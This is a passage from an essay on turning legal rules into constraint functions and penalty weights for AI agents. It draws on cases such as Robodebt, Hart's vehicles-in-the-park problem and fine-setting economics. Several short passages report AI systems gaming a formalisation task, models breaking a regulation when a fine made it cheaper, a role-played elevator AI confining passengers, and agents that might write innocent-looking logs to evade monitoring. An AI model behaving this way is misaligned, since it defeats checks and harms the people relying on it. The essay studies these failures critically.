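If the driver starts another six-day rest on the Sunday, the second week becomes legal and the third becomes illegal. The driver can repeat this indefinitely, and tachograph records may be erased after a year, so the evidence of the original offence can disappear before the driver is fined. The program in this example reads the regulation correctly. The driver broke the law by not resting enough in the first week, but the text itself assigns the violation to the wrong week.

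People who have encoded this regulation disagree even on the unit of time. Jespersen and colleagues, including Joosten, use seconds because a related regulation requires tachographs to measure time at least that finely. Müller and Joosten use minutes and cite the regulation itself as support.

Driving is just as hard to define. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, explain that a speed above zero is a poor test, because someone waiting at a red light is still driving. A running engine is no better, because on a hot day a driver may be asleep with the air conditioning on.

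Jespersen and colleagues propose that legislators write laws of this kind in precise, logical form from the start. They also consider making the algorithm itself the law, but see serious objections, because courts would lose their room to interpret it and few citizens could read it. Several of the researchers worked on a project funded by Formal Vindications, which makes legal software for road transport, so they had a stake in the idea, but anyone can check their examples against the regulation.

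### Wrong encodings in public benefits

The best-known failure is Australia's "Robodebt" system, which matched government records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but Robodebt often took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

For example, suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost their job, and lawfully claimed benefits from January to June while earning nothing. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The program would treat them as having earned that amount in every fortnight on benefits, and would calculate a debt. The arithmetic is correct, but the program uses average income instead of what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

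The government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts this way, as Witt and colleagues recount, and a class action over them ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in public administration.

One test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the averaging error, so the project needed more than better programming. Escher and colleagues cite post-mortems that trace the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to cut spending. The developers chose a cheaper and more efficient design instead of following standards that lawyers and state officials had proposed. They also built it quickly, with little testing.

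Colorado's benefits system had a different problem. It asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", and Escher and colleagues report that the word appears in no statute or administrative guidance on the programme. Testing the program on ordinary applicants might never reveal such an added condition, because most people would answer no. Checking that every condition in the code has a source in the law would reveal it immediately, and Catala files make that check easy because they keep the legal text next to the code.

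Errors like these are hard for the people affected to challenge because the software is often proprietary, few applicants know what the law entitles them to, and appeals can take years. Some people have died waiting for officials to restore healthcare that an automated system had cut off.

### Language models as encoders

Even a proficient coder reportedly encodes only four or five pages of law a day by hand. Language models are much faster. The system described in *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) took between half an hour and three hours to process each of four long documents, at a total cost of about $20. The documents included part of the EU's AI Act and the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US law on medical records.

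The system first splits a document into paragraphs, because single sentences lost nearby qualifiers and overlapping passages produced duplicate rules. It can then filter for passages that probably contain norms by looking for signs such as words of obligation, exceptions and deadlines. A language model turns each passage into rules with fixed fields, including whom the rule binds, what it requires, its conditions and its exceptions. Another model looks for omissions and conflicts, and a repair step makes small corrections. The system then merges duplicates and marks the rules that have an objective pass-or-fail test. A third of the rules from the AI Act had such a test, compared with 86 percent of those from HIPAA.

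An optional step looks for contradictions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any situation could satisfy a whole set of logical conditions. Suppose one extracted rule requires a hospital to keep a certain record and another forbids it in overlapping circumstances. No situation in the overlap can satisfy both, so the solver flags the pair for a person to review. The solver can't detect a law that the model misreads consistently, because it checks the extracted rules only against each other and not against the original text.

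Datla and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the system's output with rules that human annotators had extracted. The system found at least one rule in 55 percent of the annotators' passages from the AI Act and in 76 percent of those from HIPAA. The contents of the rules matched the human versions less well, with an average similarity across the fields of between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the abstract, the researchers describe the rules as a close match for "strong human baselines", which is fair for how well the system found the right passages but not for the contents of the rules.

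A similarity of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the content is wrong, because another language model did much of the scoring and two phrasings of the same requirement may score well below 1. The humans also found some parts of the job harder than others. They agreed strongly on whether a passage contained a rule, with a score of 0.83 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but less on whom the rule binds, with a score of 0.63 on a similar scale.

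In a separate comparison, field similarity was 0.25 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with the newer GPT-5-mini. The checking and repair steps raised GPT-5-mini's score to 0.39. With GPT-4o-mini, they raised the average slightly but reduced the share of passages covered from 0.89 to 0.80 and the match on what a rule requires from 0.40 to 0.27. Both models are small and now out of date, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

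Some of the recurring errors would matter a lot in a constraint function. The models dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and missed conditions stated elsewhere in the document. They also confused "may", "should" and "shall". If a model reads "may" as "shall", it turns a permission into an obligation, and the agent incurs a penalty for not doing something optional.

Datla and colleagues also installed three of the HIPAA rules as filters on an AI assistant. On 60 prompts, many of them designed to provoke violations, the violation rate fell from 34 to 5 percent. This is good evidence that the filters work, but it doesn't show that the rules are correct, because the model that judged the answers compared them with the extracted rules instead of HIPAA itself.

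Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, looked more closely at legal meaning, using the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One AI agent wrote a formal rule, a list of the relevant facts, and a realistic scenario ending in a yes-or-no legal question. Four other agents scored the scenario, the form of the rule, the logic and the law, and the first agent revised its draft until the average score reached 70 out of 100. From the 400 drafts that passed, human annotators picked 120 that looked clear and unambiguous and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed.

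The study doesn't report how many cases were good or bad, so it gives no error rate, but it does describe which provisions went well. The agents did best when a norm depended on a short list of explicit conditions. Article 20, for example, gives people the right to take their data to another company. In one scenario, a fitness app refused a customer's valid request. The agents encoded the right with four conditions and one exception, and correctly concluded that the customer had the right despite the refusal. They also handled some scenarios about Article 32, on data security, well when the facts spelled out the company's continuing duties.

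The language models did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by omission, and duties that depend on the level of risk. Their encodings of these provisions tended to be too permissive, whereas the human teams in the bankruptcy study made the law too strict. The two studies used different laws, so this may not be a general difference between people and models.

In one bad case, a manufacturer hired an outside health provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine. The agents applied this exception to the whole programme, although the law judges each organisation and purpose separately. Their encoding therefore also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to store workers' anxiety scores and medication use. An AI agent in that department with this encoding as its constraint function could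 copy the medical files without penalty.

In another case, the agents made proof of identity a condition for having the Article 20 right at all. A company may check who is asking before it hands over data, but the person already has the right before that check. Under the agents' version, a company that never checked anyone's identity would never owe anyone their data.

Sometimes the rule was correct but the facts were wrong. One scenario asked whether a company could pre-tick the advertising consent box on its sign-up page. The agents' list of facts described the old, lawful page instead of the proposed one. Nguyen and colleagues also found agents gaming the task. If the expected answer was "false", an agent could get it by listing no facts, since the rule then had nothing to support it.

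All the bad cases had passed the automated review. Many were well-formed and logically consistent, and a few reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers conclude that human review is still necessary, although newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

### Errors and choices

Some of these problems are plain errors, where the law settles the answer and the code gives a different one. Examples are Robodebt's averaging and the encoding that let a personnel department keep medical data. A test can catch such errors if someone writes down the facts of a case and the legally correct result, then checks whether the code gives that result.

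The expected result of a test has to come from somebody other than the encoder. The bankruptcy teams believed their tools were right, so they would have written their own misreadings into the tests. The GDPR agents had independent reviewers, but those were also language models, and they missed the same mistakes.

Tests also cover only the situations someone thought of. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed its fix.

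Other differences come from choices on which competent readers can disagree. A speed limit doesn't specify a tolerance, and the Texas school-bus law doesn't specify whether creeping forward counts as proceeding. No test can show which version is right, because nobody has the correct answer to compare the versions with.

A practical way to separate translation errors from choices the law leaves open is to have two people encode the same law independently and run both programs on the same cases. Wherever the results differ, a lawyer looks for a definition or court decision that settles the question. If one exists, at least one program has an error to fix; otherwise, someone has to choose. The paper on the speeding experiment suggests that a legislature or enforcement agency should make such choices in a written specification, so that they don't depend on which programmer gets the job. The programs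 would then agree more often, but whoever wrote the specification would still be deciding how much speeding to allow.

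## Which parts of legal meaning resist being written as a function?

A legislature can decide how much speeding to tolerate by choosing a number, but no number settles what counts as a vehicle or whether a courier knew what was in a parcel.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, a property he later called *open texture*. Logic can't decide a case in the penumbra, because someone must first choose whether to call the thing a vehicle.

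Hart also described, in effect, a constraint function for the park. A judge picks three features of a typical vehicle (it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treats them as the definition everywhere. This test bans an electric toy car but allows bicycles. It gives the same answer every time but takes no account of the rule's purpose. Adding conditions would fix those two cases, but people keep inventing new cases. For example, the test would allow a pavement delivery robot because it carries nobody.

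Lon Fuller thought the problem also affected apparently clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about a working Second World War truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but a rule against vehicles in the park hardly seems meant to keep out a war memorial.

Fuller's other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A function that detects sleep would flag the passenger but not the man with the blanket. Fuller suggested that a judge could release the passenger, fine the man with the blanket, and still be faithful to the law.

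*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises the dispute between Hart and Fuller, in which Fuller held that a rule's language could never settle a legal outcome by itself. If so, an encoder can't rely on a definition of "vehicle" even for trucks. But Fuller agreed that some cases are easy. A noisy car must stay out whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or pedestrians. An encoder can therefore look for cases where the outcome is the same under every plausible purpose, and write the function for those. Hart warned lawyers against preoccupation with the penumbra, the borderline cases of a rule. He and Fuller disagreed about why easy cases are easy, but a delivery van taking a shortcut through the park is an easy case on both accounts.

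*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) builds on this division. In its design, a language model translates law into an extended version of Catala, and a separate program checks the result. For deadlines and tax calculations, the program proves that the answer follows from the encoded rules. For open-textured questions, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step, and it marks where someone used judgment. This is probably the best reply to Hart's problem, although a consistent misreading of the statute could still pass the check.

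Heydari and Leowald also argue that open texture shrinks as courts decide cases, an idea they take from John Horty's work on precedent. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because the danger its motor and speed pose to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A motor scooter poses the same danger, so the next court must ban it too. A child's tricycle doesn't, so the court must allow it. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way. A function could store these rankings and return "undecided" for the ambulance.

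### Reasonable care

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately use vague words like "reasonable" and "fair" to give judges the discretion to avoid the unjust results a strict rule would sometimes produce. An encoding that removes the vagueness also removes that discretion.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that nobody can break terms like "reasonable" down into well-defined factors. For example, passing a row of parked cars at 20 mph may be reasonable until a ball rolls out between two of them.

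A function can still detect some careless driving. A van that can't stop within the distance visible ahead is almost certainly being driven carelessly, and a computer can test for that. A positive number indicates carelessness, but a 0 doesn't establish that the van was driven with reasonable care.

Heydari and Leowald's approach suggests another partial test, which is whether the agent considered every relevant factor, such as visibility, pedestrians and stopping distance. This is easy to check from a log, but an agent could record all of these factors and still drive too fast.

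### Intent and knowledge

Two couriers deliver identical parcels containing illegal drugs. One knows what is inside and the other has no reason to suspect it. In many legal systems only the first has committed a crime, but a function that takes only outward behaviour as input returns the same number for both. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Speeding laws are easier to encode partly because they generally apply whatever the driver knew or intended.

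Courts can't observe mental states either, so they infer them from conduct and circumstances. Fuller suggested reading "sleep" in the station law as settling down "to spend the night, or as if to spend the night". The words "as if" let a judge rely on outward signs, such as the blanket and pillow, and a constraint function can do the same.

Software also leaves records that people don't. A designer could say that an agent "knew" about the drugs if it put the probability that they were present above some threshold. To test for intent, the designer could rerun the decision with the suspected aim removed. Suppose a delivery van parks across a rival's loading bay. If it parks in the same place when the rival is closed, the obstruction was probably a side effect, but if it parks elsewhere, blocking the rival was probably the aim.

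These tests can be checked, but the designer has chosen the threshold, and the legal outcome may depend on what the company knew rather than what its software estimated. The records can also mislead. On the monitoring of AI reasoning, Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites an Anthropic paper titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. If designers penalise an agent for what its log reveals, it may learn to write a more innocent-looking log without changing what it does.

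### Police, prosecutors and judges

Officials don't act on every violation. Police officers overlook minor speeding, prosecutors drop cases and judges choose between sentences. Hart described sentencing as a balance between protecting society, limiting the misery punishment causes and helping the offender reform. He contrasted it with mechanically applying a "tariff of penalties", which closely resembles a table of strictness weights.

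A function can report violations without accounting for discretion when the law resembles a speed limit, where the legal maximum is clear even if the police tolerate a little more. The usual justification is that discretion concerns what happens after a violation. This is less convincing for broad laws that are bearable only because officials apply them sensibly. For example, an agent that enforced Fuller's law against sleeping in stations to the letter would act against every passenger who dozed off.

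Copying what officials do would be worse. An agent that learned the law from a record of fines would treat roads the police don't patrol as having no speed limit. Officials can also use discretion for bad ends, as in Hart's example of Nazi courts, which could choose sentences intelligently with the aim of terrorising the public.

Judges also use discretion in deciding what the law requires. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares how closely human judges and language models follow the formal law. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning followed it less closely than the judges did, and the difference was small. But according to the paper, when the legal test is a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion it allows. An agent that always gives the formal answer may therefore miss part of the law.

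### New judgments and other places

A function can take location and date as inputs, which handles simple differences such as how far from a school bus a van must stop in Texas and Hawaii. Writing the function is harder when two legal systems apply to the same act. Heydari and Leowald give the example of a transaction that one sanctions regime prohibits and another permits. Their language labels each result as a prohibition, permission or obligation, so a program can detect the difference. An agent can satisfy both regimes by not making the transaction, but not if the second regime requires it.

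New judgments can change what an encoding should contain even when the statute stays the same. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) notes that "sometimes bees are legally fish." In 2022, a California appeals court held that bumblebees could count as fish under the state's endangered-species law, which defines fish to include invertebrates. A programmer who had used a biology textbook's list of fish would have had to correct the function.

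Courts also overturn their own precedents, which weakens the argument that open texture steadily shrinks. Caputo cites *Dobbs*, the 2022 US Supreme Court decision that ended the federal right to abortion. The majority described following precedent as a norm but "not an inexorable command". Someone therefore has to keep a stored ranking of reasons up to date, which requires interpreting each new judgment.

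### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Programmers and lawyers often encode the same text differently. Language models also disagree when they only have to judge whether someone followed a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule, using real conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. The study tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then used 5,000 conversations for the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

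They measured disagreement as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of the five model judges that gave answer $y$ (yes or no). The entropy is 0 if all five agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios, and for two rules this happened in over 85 percent of scenarios. One of them required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. That wording may explain the disagreement, since a reply that gives a pasta recipe, for example, doesn't discriminate but doesn't clearly recognize any rights either.

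He and his colleagues then told the models how to interpret the rules, testing 12 methods: a narrow reading based on the text, a broad one based on purpose, and ten based on the canons that American judges use. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method, so giving them one usually reduced it. But the effect depended on the rule. Most methods increased agreement on a rule about not making assumptions about the user. On a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, all but one of the methods broke up more agreement than they created.

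The researchers also tried rewriting rules. This time one model judged each conversation 12 times, using a different method each time, while a smaller model edited the rule to reduce disagreement among the judgments. "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. The new wording doesn't look much clearer to a human, so the improvement may depend on how that model interprets it.

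Another rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under the rewritten version, replies must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the new wording turns an obligation into a prohibition. The pasta recipe clearly complies with the new rule, while the old one arguably required it to denounce torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions didn't think the meaning had changed substantially.

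One rewriting method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include an original, safety-promoting "song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the rule no longer has anything to do with long-term risks. The other method, which rewarded the editing model for staying close to the original text, changed meanings less.

### Why agreement isn't enough

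He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still not match what the rule's author intended. Their results also show how much agreement depends on the choice of judges. The equality rule was one of the two rules that the five models disagreed on most often. But it produced the least disagreement of all 56 rules when a single model used different methods of interpretation, so a test on that model alone would have made it seem one of the clearest.

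In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the humans, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). That average is an unreliable benchmark because the humans disagreed so much, but the result still shows that models can share a scoring pattern that people don't.

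Judges can also agree because they ignore the facts. Five copies of a program that always answers "no" would agree on every rule, giving an entropy of 0 each time.

In Hart's penumbra, there may be no correct answer for a panel of models to find until a court gives one. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly argues that no objective standard exists for grading models as judges. If five models agree that a scooter is a vehicle, their agreement may be a good prediction of what a court will decide, but it doesn't bind anyone.

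### Constraining judges and constraining models

Caputo argues that legal theorists and AI researchers are both trying to work out how to control a powerful decision-maker in situations nobody foresaw. Judges extend patterns from precedent, much as language models extend patterns from training data. When the past supports several answers, judges turn to values such as justice. Developers train their models to prefer some answers, often using written principles.

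Those principles have open texture too. Caputo quotes Anthropic researchers who tried training a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity, and who conceded that this leaves the model to decide what the principle means. Adding instructions for interpretation helps only partly because, as Hart observed, canons of interpretation are themselves general rules in general words and need interpreting too. This may be why most of the methods in the experiment by He and colleagues made results worse for the rule about humanity's benefit.

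Caputo's remedy is to add worked cases, as courts do. In one project he describes, experts identified facts that would change their view of a chatbot's answer, such as the user being a child. A language model then produced variations of each case, and members of the public judged the answers. For a constraint function, the equivalent would be a published list of decided cases that it has to get right, and anyone could test the function against the list. But the list doesn't settle cases that aren't on it, because a new case resembles the decided ones in some ways and differs in others, and someone has to decide which similarities matter.

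Judges also publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Models mostly lack such controls. He et al. note that AI training has no comparable review of how a model interprets its principles.

### Four ways to handle a vague term

An encoder can replace a vague term with a narrow test, as Hart's judge did with "vehicle". Anyone can then check whether the agent passed the test, but the agent could pass it and still break the law. Making the test stricter than the law reduces this risk. A van that never enters a park can't break the park rule, whatever "vehicle" means, though it also can't deliver to the park café when the council allows it. A stricter test doesn't help when caution is itself a risk, as when a van drives so slowly that it obstructs traffic.

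Another option is to have a language model inside the function decide whether the term applies. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 138 insurance disputes, using 15 models and nine wordings of each question. Some wordings reversed the answer options or added a "not". Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plainest version of the question.

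GPT-4 did best. With a cut-off tuned to the human answers, it matched the majority of people in 83 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". It differed from the majority on a claim by a sculptor whose bathtub cracked while full of paint. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water". GPT-4's answer leaned strongly towards coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought she was covered.

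These models are old, and some of the wordings confused even people. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, although they still sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers. Even with a much better model, the function would be harder to check, because an auditor could save the model and the exact question and rerun them but couldn't trace the answer back to the statute. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the answer suits them. An agent that writes its own description of the facts could learn to do the same.

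The function could return a probability of illegality instead of yes or no. An act with a 10 percent chance of being illegal would carry a tenth of the full penalty. This represents doubtful cases more accurately, but like any finite penalty, it lets the agent take the risk if the gain is large enough. It also makes the function a forecast of what courts will do. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn once wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself, but Hart notes that Llewellyn later called these "unhappy words".

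A single case can't show that a 10 percent estimate was wrong. An auditor would need many similar decided cases, and most doubtful acts never reach a court. Purushothama and colleagues caution that the probability a language model assigns to the word "yes" doesn't measure the model's confidence, so it can't substitute for those cases. In the bathtub case, GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than for "not covered".

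Finally, the agent can refer the question to a person. In a 2024 dialogue that He and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. After a passenger told it about a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator for their own safety. The doors were still closed sixteen hours later in the role-play, when it first suggested contacting the building's management.

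A designer could require a referral whenever the encoded rules conflict, no precedent covers the case, or a panel of models disagrees. An auditor could check from the log that the agent asked, waited and followed the answer. But the auditor couldn't tell from the log whether the answer was right, and the remote assistant in Austin gave the Waymo car a wrong one. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. A van can stop behind a bus until someone replies, but if a child runs into the road, it has to act before anyone can reply.

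## Where do the strictness weights come from?

After an encoder writes a constraint function, someone has to choose its strictness weight. "Strictness" can mean how serious the harm is, since driving past children as they leave a bus is worse than blocking a loading bay. It can mean legal force, which a statute has and safety advice lacks. It can also mean confidence that the norm applies, which is low when Hart's rule against vehicles in the park is applied to a delivery robot.

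A single weight can combine the severity of a harm, the chance that a norm applies, and whether the norm is legally binding, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell which to change after a court ruling or a new statute. Suppose a designer gives three norms a weight of 5 each. A ban on driving through play areas addresses a harm that deserves a weight of 50, but there is only a 10 percent chance that the ban covers a particular lane, so the designer enters 5. A company guideline against leaving medicine on doorsteps addresses an equally serious harm, but the designer gives it a lower weight because it isn't law. A parking ban is binding and clearly applies, but breaking it does little damage. If a court then rules that the play-area ban covers the lane, the ban's weight should rise to 50. If the legislature turns the guideline into a statute, the guideline's weight should rise too.

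### Asking experts

The simplest source of weights is a panel of experts. Tummala and Inclezan use penalties from 1 to 3 in their simulated car, but they expect specialists in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values.

Experts will probably agree more about how to rank rules by strictness than about what number to give each one. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) cites research by Kahneman and Sunstein in which people ranked wrongs consistently by seriousness but attached inconsistent sums of money to them. American juries get almost no instructions on how much to award in punitive damages, the extra damages meant to punish a wrongdoer, and their awards have ranged from a tenth of the victim's compensation to 410,000 times as much.

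A weighted sum depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their order. For example, the scales 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 100 both rank violations as light, medium and grave. But an agent would commit one grave violation to avoid four light ones on the first scale, and only to avoid more than 100 on the second.

Cooter proposes calculating the penalty from a standard of care that people already accept. Suppose social norms require someone to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a child's accidental death by 0.0001. Liability for the death should then be $100 / 0.0001 = $1 million, which is just enough to make a self-interested firm willing to pay for the precaution. Similarly, if people expect a van to give up one point of task score to reduce the chance of hitting a child by 0.0001, the penalty for hitting a child should be 10,000 points. The method compares spending with a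 reduction in risk, so nobody has to decide what a child's life is worth.

The weight still depends on which precaution the designer starts from. Cooter cites Viscusi's figures for the cost per life saved of American safety regulations, which ranged from $100,000 for unvented space heaters to $72 billion for formaldehyde. A weight based on the formaldehyde rule would be 720,000 times as large as one based on the heater rule. Cooter sees this spread as a reason to apply one figure everywhere, but someone then has to choose it.

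### Fines, prices and sanctions

Statutes already contain numbers chosen by a legislature, which gives them more authority than a panel's scores, but they make strange weights. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) lists some Israeli fines from the late 1990s: 75 shekels for illegal parking, 360 for not clearing up after a dog, and 1,000 plus other penalties for driving through a red light. An agent that used these fines alone as weights would treat failing to clear up after a dog three times (1,080 shekels) as worse than driving through a red light once.

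One problem is that a fine is often only part of the punishment. Serious offences also carry prison sentences, which have no obvious monetary equivalent and cannot be imposed on a van.

Even a well-chosen fine may be unsuitable as a weight. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. The Living Economics teaching page *Prices and Sanctions?* illustrates this with two fines. Many drivers think of a parking fine as the cost of a convenience, but a drunk-driving fine punishes something nobody should do at all. A weighted sum can't represent this difference because it subtracts both fines from the task score, treating both as prices.

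Prices and sanctions are also set differently. In his 1999 paper, Cooter bases a price on the victim's harm, so that people go ahead only if they gain more than the victim loses. A sanction has to exceed the wrongdoer's gain. In the two-route example, the van gained 5 points by speeding. If speeding does 4 points of harm, the van would still speed at a price of 4, whereas a sanction has to be above 5.

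When the delivery company doubles the points for each parcel, the gain from speeding rises to 10. A weight set as a price should stay at 4 because the harm is the same, but a weight set as a sanction now has to be above 10. A designer who doesn't know which of the two a weight represents can't tell whether to update it.

Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, argues that conventional law and economics misses distinctions of this kind because it adopts the viewpoint of the "bad man", the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's term for someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. That is also a fair description of an agent that maximises its task score minus fines.

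### The day-care experiment

People can also come to treat a fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late.

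Before the fine, those six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. While the fine was in force, the average was about 16. The centres then dropped the fine, but the average over the last four weeks was nearly 19. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Parents may have learned that a small fine was the worst that could happen to them, or they may have begun to see the teacher's patience as a service they could buy rather than a favour. Either way, Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

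The result may not hold everywhere. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys, who anticipated less lateness when there was a fine. Such expectations are weaker evidence than the behaviour of the parents in Haifa, but the Haifa study covered only ten centres in one part of one city.

Some language models react to small fines much as those parents did. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

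When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model chose one only 34 percent of the time. That fine equals the extra cost of complying, so breaking the rule was cheaper when an audit was unlikely. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100 percent.

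Each of these figures comes from at most 25 runs, but a fall from 100 to 34 percent is much too large to be chance. Five of the 12 models still complied every time under the small fine. When the regulation was worded more neutrally, though, mentioning a small fine reduced compliance in half the models. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions for models that respond this way.

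### Harm divided by the chance of detection

Economists who study law would reply that these fines were simply too small. If an offence does harm $h$ and the authorities catch a fraction $p$ of offenders, the standard formula is:

$$\text{fine} = \frac{h}{p}$$

For an offence that does $100 of harm and has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine should be $1,000. An offender then pays $100 on average, which equals the harm. (This assumes that offenders care only about the average cost and not about the risk itself.)

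Fines set this way would be less arbitrary, but a designer still couldn't copy them as weights. The van's constraint function penalizes every violation it can detect, so for the van $p$ is 1 and the right weight is $100. Copying the $1,000 would make the van ten times too strict about this offence, and stricter still about offences the police hardly ever notice. To recover the harm, the designer would have to multiply each fine by the detection rate the legislature assumed, which statutes don't normally state.

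The formula also puts a price on the offence, so anyone who would gain more than $100 can commit it and come out ahead on average. That may be acceptable for parking, but few people would accept it for drunk driving, however much the driver wanted to get home.

### Learning weights from conduct

Designers can also infer weights from how good drivers behave, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose these drivers face the van's original choice and take the lawful route Y, giving up 5 points to avoid a violation of size 2. Then $2w > 5$, where $w$ is the weight they put on speeding, so $w$ is above 2.5. If they do speed when the same violation gains them 12 points, then $2w < 12$, so $w$ is below 6. Watching more choices narrows the range.

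Real drivers don't always choose the same route, so learning methods usually work with probabilities. In one common model, the odds of taking route Y over route X are $e^{2w-5}$. If drivers take Y 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so $2w - 5 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $w$ is about 3.2.

Learning weights from observed behavior works poorly for the most important norms. If no driver in the data ever passes a stopped school bus, a weight of 1,000 fits the data about as well as a weight of a million. For minor norms, the agent may learn custom instead of law. If most drivers go 5 mph over the limit, the agent will learn that speeding by that much carries almost no penalty. The designer can exclude those drivers from the data, but doing so requires the designer to decide what counts as good driving.

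Designers can also ask people which of two outcomes is better. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that systems trained this way treat an undecided answer either as no information or as a sign that the two outcomes are about equally good. But the person may be torn between goals that can't be traded off against each other. If the system records a tie, it learns a trade-off between those goals that the person never accepted.

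### Legal balancing

Courts often say they weigh one consideration against another, which suggests looking to legal theory for the weights. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1967 that legal principles have weight but rules don't. A rule either applies or doesn't, and if it applies, it settles the matter. A principle counts in favour of a result, but it can lose to a weightier principle and still be part of the law.

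Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a New York court in 1889 refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. That principle does not always prevail. For example, someone who trespasses on land openly for long enough can become its legal owner.

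If Dworkin is right, the principles behind a speed limit, such as safety, have weights but the limit itself does not, so a designer who gives it one is treating a rule as a principle. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a similar division for an AI assistant, in which hard constraints rule out some options and a value function ranks the rest.

For principles, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a weight formula. With $A$ for what he calls abstract weight, it is:

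$$W_{1,2} = \frac{I_1 \times A_1 \times R_1}{I_2 \times A_2 \times R_2}$$

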